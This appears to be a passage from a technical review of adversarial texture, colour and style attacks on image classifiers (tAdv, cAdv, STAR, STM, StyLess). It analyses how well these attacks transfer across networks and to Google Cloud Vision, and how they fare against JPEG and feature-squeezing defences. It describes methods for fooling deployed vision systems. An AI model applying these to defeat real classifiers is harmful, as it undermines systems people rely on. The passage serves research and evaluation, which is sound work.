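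Both scores also measure distance from the original photograph, which relates to whether people would notice a change rather than whether they would find it plausible. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* uses SSIM as a stand-in for realism and finds that it falls as the damage gets stronger. But real rust would also lower a sign's SSIM, so the score can't be used to distinguish convincing damage from unconvincing damage.

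Fazlija and colleagues used rank correlation to compare 15 image-similarity measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with their human ratings. The correlation is 1 when a measure and the ratings put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. No measure was reliable for all six attacks in the main study. The most consistent, a learned score called TOPIQ, reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv but only 0.10 for AdvPP. SSIM was the worst of the 15 for SemanticAdv, at 0.07.

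Scores that compare whole collections of images did no better. The Fréchet distance, which compares the feature statistics of two collections, ranked NCF as the most realistic of the six attacks and AdvPP as the least, while people ranked AdvPP as the most realistic and NCF as the least. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, since the distance tends to be higher for small collections and AdvPP had only 241 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF.

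Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a cheap substitute for human raters. It gave negative ratings to about 90% of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP.

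## Do these attacks fool models they were not made for?

An attacker who makes an image on a surrogate model only has to submit it to the target once, avoiding the thousands of queries that PatchAttack or StyleFool can need. Bhattad and colleagues claim that tAdv's large, structured changes transfer between models better than small pixel changes.

### tAdv on three networks

In the next table, an attack is white-box if its examples were made and tested on the same network. cAdv is the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues. BIM and Carlini-Wagner are attacks that keep pixel changes small.

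| Attack | Made on | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DenseNet-121 | Tested on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tAdv | ResNet-50 | 99.00% | 24.51% | 34.84% |
| tAdv | DenseNet-121 | 21.16% | 99.83% | 32.56% |
| tAdv | VGG-19 | 20.21% | 24.40% | 99.89% |
| cAdv | ResNet-50 | 99.83% | 28.56% | 31.00% |
| cAdv | DenseNet-121 | 18.13% | 99.83% | 29.43% |
| cAdv | VGG-19 | 22.94% | 26.39% | 100.00% |
| BIM | ResNet-50 | 100.00% | 17.33% | 12.95% |
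| Carlini-Wagner | ResNet-50 | 98.85% | 16.50% | 11.00% |

tAdv transfers better than BIM, but it still fails on roughly two thirds to four fifths of photographs when the target is a different network.

tAdv could fool VGG-19 more often because it measures texture with VGG-19, whichever network it attacks. cAdv is a useful comparison because it has no texture loss, and its rates are also highest on VGG-19. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fool VGG-19 more often than ResNet-50, by 11.4 percentage points for tAdv and 11.3 for cAdv, so measuring texture with VGG-19 seems to make no difference. Examples made on ResNet-50 fool VGG-19 more often than DenseNet-121, by 10.3 points for tAdv but only 2.4 for cAdv. Measuring texture with VGG-19 might add about eight points there, but most of the transfer must have another cause.

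The texture itself is a more likely cause. At the same texture weight, texture alone made ResNet-50 output the chosen class for 25% of photographs, even though the changes weren't tailored to ResNet-50. If umbrella texture affects DenseNet-121 about as much, it would account for nearly all of the 24.51%, and the adversarial loss would add almost nothing on unseen networks. This is an inference, because Bhattad and colleagues didn't test texture alone on other networks.

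Their results on ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, partly support it. Raising the texture weight from 250 to 1000 increased tAdv's success there from 10.9% to 19.12%. Running three rounds of optimisation at the lower weight increased it only to 15.21%, though it changed the pixels slightly more. The amount of texture therefore seems to matter more than how much the pixels change. But 10.9% is well below 25%, so the same texture probably affects ResNet-152 less than ResNet-50.

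cAdv transfers about as well as tAdv without borrowing any texture, perhaps because it borrows colours instead. When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack alter its colouring network freely, photographs aimed at "golf cart" turned green, like the grass in real golf-cart pictures. The version in the table has less freedom but may still add some of the target class's colours.

Part of tAdv's lead over BIM may also come from its larger pixel changes. Bhattad and colleagues don't report how well the relaxed BIM from their user study transfers.

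### After JPEG compression and feature squeezing

A defender can process every image before classifying it, either with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, or with feature squeezing, which rounds colours to fewer levels or smooths the image. Bhattad and colleagues made all the examples in the next table on ResNet-50 without taking these steps into account. In the last two rows, the defender replaces the network instead of processing the image.

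| Defence or target | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | tAdv | cAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.85% | 99.00% | 99.83% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 12.73% | 11.50% | 32.89% | 42.61% |
| Colours rounded to 5 bits | 86.66% | 30.50% | 89.74% | 69.67% |
| Colours rounded to 4 bits | 28.62% | 12.00% | 62.79% | 38.39% |
| 2 × 2 smoothing | 34.28% | 22.00% | 54.94% | 34.34% |
| 3 × 3 smoothing | 21.56% | 14.50% | 38.92% | 40.78% |
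| ResNet-152 | 1.08% | 1.08% | 10.9% | 14.13% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 1.38% | 1.38% | 2.10% | 12.5% |

The size of the pixel changes probably explains the rounding results. Rounding to five bits leaves 32 levels per colour, about 8 brightness steps apart, and BIM's largest changes, about 13 steps, often survive. Rounding to four bits leaves 16 levels, 17 steps apart, and removes many of BIM's changes. tAdv's largest changes, about 50 steps, are too big for either setting to remove.

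JPEG compression stops about two thirds of tAdv's examples from working. tAdv makes fine-grained changes, which compression tends to discard, while cAdv's smooth patches of colour survive better. The defence might do worse against an attacker who included compression in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did with changes of view.

It is unclear whether these percentages count all errors or only those that produce the attacker's chosen label. The table's caption calls them misclassification rates, which suggests all errors, but the paper's text describes targeted attacks. The last row fits a targeted count better. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks usually misclassify many unaltered photographs; the one that Yang and colleagues attacked got 38.4% wrong. If all errors counted, BIM's 1.38% would mean that the network classified almost every photograph correctly, even after the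 attack.

However, if the rates count only targeted successes, BIM's 17.33% on DenseNet-121 is hard to explain. Examples made on ResNet-50 should fool ResNet-152 at least as easily as they fool DenseNet-121, yet BIM's rate on ResNet-152 is only 1.08%. The two tables may count different things, or one may contain an error. BIM and Carlini-Wagner also have identical rates on both versions of ResNet-152, which is odd.

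Texture alone gives 25% of photographs the chosen label, and these photographs also count as errors. Texture could therefore explain much of tAdv's transfer, whether we count only photographs that receive the chosen label or all that receive a wrong one.

### AdvCam's two VGG-19 networks

Duan and colleagues ran grey-box tests of AdvCam, making the attacks on one VGG-19 (the surrogate) and testing them on another (the target). The attacker didn't know the target's exact weights but did know its architecture and training data, which is more than most attackers of a real system would know.

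Attacks transfer easily between very similar networks. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random seed. They then optimised a single perturbation to make the network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. The success rate was about the same or slightly lower on networks they hadn't used in the optimisation. Optimising against up to seven networks at once didn't improve transfer.

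Gupta and colleagues allowed much larger pixel changes than most transfer studies do, so their result may not hold for small perturbations. But AdvCam's changes are also large, so AdvCam's success on a second VGG-19 is weak evidence that a stain made on VGG-19 would fool a network with a different design.

### How STAR looks for examples that transfer

Two networks trained on the same photographs usually place the boundary between two classes in slightly different positions. An adversarial image just across the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. STAR therefore searches for images that keep fooling the surrogate when their pixels change slightly.

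It borrows a method called reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give its objective as

$$\max_{x'}\,L\big(f(x'+n),y\big),\qquad n=\arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}L\big(f(x'+n),y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true class $y$, so a high loss means a wrong answer. The inner step finds the small perturbation $n$ that does most to restore the correct answer. The outer step then changes the image $x'$ so that the classifier is wrong even with $n$ added.

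Suppose one altered photograph leaves the true class 6 points behind another class in the surrogate's scores, but a small perturbation can put the true class 1 point ahead. A second leaves the true class only 3 points behind, but no small perturbation can bring it closer than 2. An ordinary attack would select the first image because its gap is larger before any perturbation, whereas RAP would select the second because its gap survives the worst small perturbation. AdvCam's maximum over camera views applies the same idea to rotation and lighting.

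Luo and colleagues run 40 inner steps and combine the result with AdvST's image losses. The sign error in their printed formulas also makes the inner step raise the classifier's loss instead of lowering it. They also resize the image at random during the optimisation and use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Both techniques are known to improve transfer, so the inner step may not account for all of STAR's improvement over AdvST.

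### STAR's results on unseen networks

The next table shows untargeted success rates from Luo and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Each rate is averaged over the five networks other than the surrogate, which is the network whose gradients were used to make the adversarial examples. Each surrogate is also a target for examples made on the others, and AlexNet is always a target.

| Surrogate | STAR | AdvST | DiffAttack |
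|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 66% | 65% |
| Inception-v3 | 92% | 41% | 35% |
| VGG-19 | 89% | 65% | 66% |
| DenseNet-201 | 94% | 82% | 79% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 92% | 42% | 63% |

STAR has the highest average success rate for every surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rates range from 84% on Inception-v3 to 100% on AlexNet. In their abstract, Luo and colleagues report 95% black-box success, 24% better than earlier style attacks. These figures match the table only if the averages include ResNet-50, where the attack is white-box. Without ResNet-50, STAR averages 94% and leads AdvST by 28 points.

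All six networks are convolutional and date from 2012 to 2018. Errors on unaltered photographs don't seem to explain the high rates. Some colour attacks in the same comparison fooled even AlexNet only 9% to 11% of the time, so the classifiers must have recognised most of the original photographs.

The style change might explain part of the success, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often each target misclassifies photographs stylised without an adversarial loss. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, which introduces an attack called STM, random restyling alone lowered the average accuracy of six networks from 91.45% to 30.52%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 11.6% and Inception-ResNet-v2's from 100% to 49.7%, so each target needs its own baseline.

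STAR's baseline could be high if its stated limit of 16 brightness steps per pixel didn't apply to these tests, because strong stylisation could then account for many of the errors. If the limit did apply, the style change was fairly weak and would probably cause fewer errors by itself. Luo and colleagues would then be wrong to call the attack "unrestricted", and they should have compared it with other norm-bounded attacks designed to transfer.

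Luo and colleagues also tested STAR on a vision transformer (ViT), but only using CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes. A ViT splits an image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention, instead of sliding filters across the image.

| Surrogate | STAR on ViT | AdvST on ViT | STAR's range on unseen convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 79% | 69% | 97–100% |
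| VGG-19 | 83% | 67% | 92–99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 76% | 66% | 87–100% |

The transformer was the hardest target for each of these surrogates, although STAR still fooled it more than 75% of the time. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels square and contain much less texture than ImageNet photographs, so the rates may not apply to larger images. With ResNet-56 as the surrogate, STAR fooled ResNet-56 itself only 92% of the time, less often than it fooled the three unseen convolutional networks. This is puzzling because an attack normally does best on the model that supplies its gradients.

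### Changing the style during the attack

STM and StyLess vary the photograph's style while they optimise an ordinary pixel perturbation. This makes the perturbation depend less on the photograph's own colours and textures, so it transfers better to other models. The finished image keeps the photograph's original style, and each pixel changes by at most 16 brightness steps.

At each of its ten steps, STM makes 20 randomly restyled copies of the current image $x'$. It mixes each copy $x_s$ with the original $x$ and adds random noise $r$:

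$$\bar x=0.5\,x+0.5\,x_s+r.$$

It then averages the surrogate's gradients over the 20 mixtures and updates the perturbation with the average. A change that only works with one set of colours helps on few of the mixtures, so it has little influence on the average.

Mixing keeps the copies recognisable to the surrogate, as does retraining the style-transfer network with four classifiers. The next table shows untargeted success as components are added one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last row gives the average accuracy of six networks before any attack.

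| Measure | No restyling | Restyling | Plus retraining | Plus mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on Inception-v4 | 49.7% | 57.8% | 71.9% | 90.8% |
| Success on Inception-ResNet-v2 | 47.1% | 55.3% | 70.3% | 90.1% |
| Success on adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.9% | 18.8% | 26.0% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy on the copies | 91.45% | 30.52% | 50.55% | 81.57% |

Restyling alone adds only about eight points. Mixing half of the original image back in adds between 19 and 20 points, so STM seems to work best when the copies look different but remain recognisable.

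STM reached 90.8% on Inception-v4, while the best earlier method in the comparison, which varies the image's frequencies instead of its style, reached 87.5%. With Inception-v4 or ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the two methods did about equally well on most of the ordinary networks. STM's advantage was larger on three adversarially trained networks, where it averaged 7.45 points higher across four surrogates.

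The results on adversarially trained networks are also cleaner evidence of transfer, because those networks played no part in the retraining. The four classifiers that guided the retraining included Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, which were later targets, so STM had some indirect access to networks that count as unseen in the tests.

Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, vary the style inside the surrogate instead of producing restyled images. They insert an AdaIN-type layer near the start of the network. For a feature channel, the new mean and standard deviation are

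$$\mu=\beta\big(\lambda\mu_x+(1-\lambda)\mu_s\big),\qquad \sigma=\gamma\big(\lambda\sigma_x+(1-\lambda)\sigma_s\big),$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ come from the photograph, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ come from a random image. Liang and Xiao draw $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2, so most of the style comes from the random image, and draw the scaling factors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. They discard any setting that stops the surrogate from recognising the photograph. Each step combines the gradients of ten of these altered surrogates with those of the original, and the method needs no decoder.

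The idea came from tracking losses during ordinary attacks. As the optimisation continued, the loss grew much faster on the unaltered surrogate than on restyled versions of it. Liang and Xiao conclude that the perturbation relied on that network's response to style, which other networks may not share.

StyLess raised BIM's success rate on Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 68.3% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 59.2% to 78.9% when BIM also used momentum. The gain was about three points for combinations of attacks that already succeeded about 95% of the time. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, StyLess raised BIM's rate from 21.6% to 34.6%. Changing the standard deviations helped more than changing the means, and changing the means alone had almost no effect with ResNet-50.

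Liang and Xiao also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 1,000 photographs. StyLess raised the success rate of a strong combined attack from 75.6% to 85.2%. An attack counted as a success when the service's top label changed. Many labels can be reasonable for one photograph, so a change from "dog" to "terrier" might count. A control with random noise of the same size would have shown how often the top label changes without an attack.

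The argument that reliance on style hurts transfer is compatible with the texture explanation for tAdv if the two concern different things. Umbrella texture may lead many networks to predict "umbrella", while a perturbation tuned to ResNet-50's response to a photograph's colours may fool only ResNet-50.

### Transformers and the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested many transfer attacks under the same conditions, because researchers often choose different targets and compare their attacks with weak ones. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, usually made the attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 16 brightness steps. The targets included convolutional networks, transformers and five defences. Several newer attacks were weaker than older ones.

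The next table averages their untargeted success rates. OPS, the strongest attack shown, combines image transformations with random perturbations.

| Attack | Three unseen convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 29% | 12% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 50% | 23% | 14.5% |
| DiffAttack | 50% | 42% | 30.7% |
| RAP | 79% | 43% | 23.8% |
| STM | 89% | 72% | 56.7% |
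| OPS | 99% | 95% | 90.6% |

Success on convolutional networks does not reliably predict success on transformers. RAP, which STAR borrows, fooled VGG-16 with 87.8% of its images but ViT with only 23.8%. STAR might do better on transformers because it adds style and other techniques, but its ImageNet results include no transformer. OPS reached very high success rates on both kinds of network without adding a visible style.

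DiffAttack, which edits an image through a diffusion model, weakened less on transformers than the pixel attacks did. It matched BIM with momentum on convolutional networks but was nearly twice as successful on transformers. The success of changes that look like part of the scene may depend less on a network's design, but one attack isn't enough to show this for texture and style attacks in general. The benchmark's untargeted tables don't include tAdv, AdvCam, STAR or StyLess.

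Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. For example, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled Inception-v3 69% of the time in Luo and colleagues' tests but 47.1% of the time in the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so their rates on defended models, too, include any errors the models would make without an attack. On an adversarially trained network, BIM scored 39.7% and STM 49.0%. Nearly every attack scored about 40% or more there, even those that transferred poorly to other models, which suggests that the network misclassifies roughly 40% of the photographs without any attack. STM may therefore have added only about nine percentage points.

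Targeted transfer is much harder. STM's success rate fell from 90.2% to 14.9% on VGG-16 and from 56.7% to 3.4% on ViT when it had to produce a chosen class. The best attack in that comparison reached 80.5% and 41.5%, respectively. If tAdv's 34.84% on VGG-19 is a targeted rate, it is surprisingly high for a 14-step attack with no special technique for transfer. The texture borrowed from the target class could explain it, or the figure could include any misclassification, not just those into the target class.

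The four transformers in the benchmark date from 2020 and 2021. The benchmark doesn't test the attacks on CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned pictures and classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. These models learn from different data and with a different goal than ImageNet classifiers, so the benchmark's rates can't predict how often the attacks would fool them.
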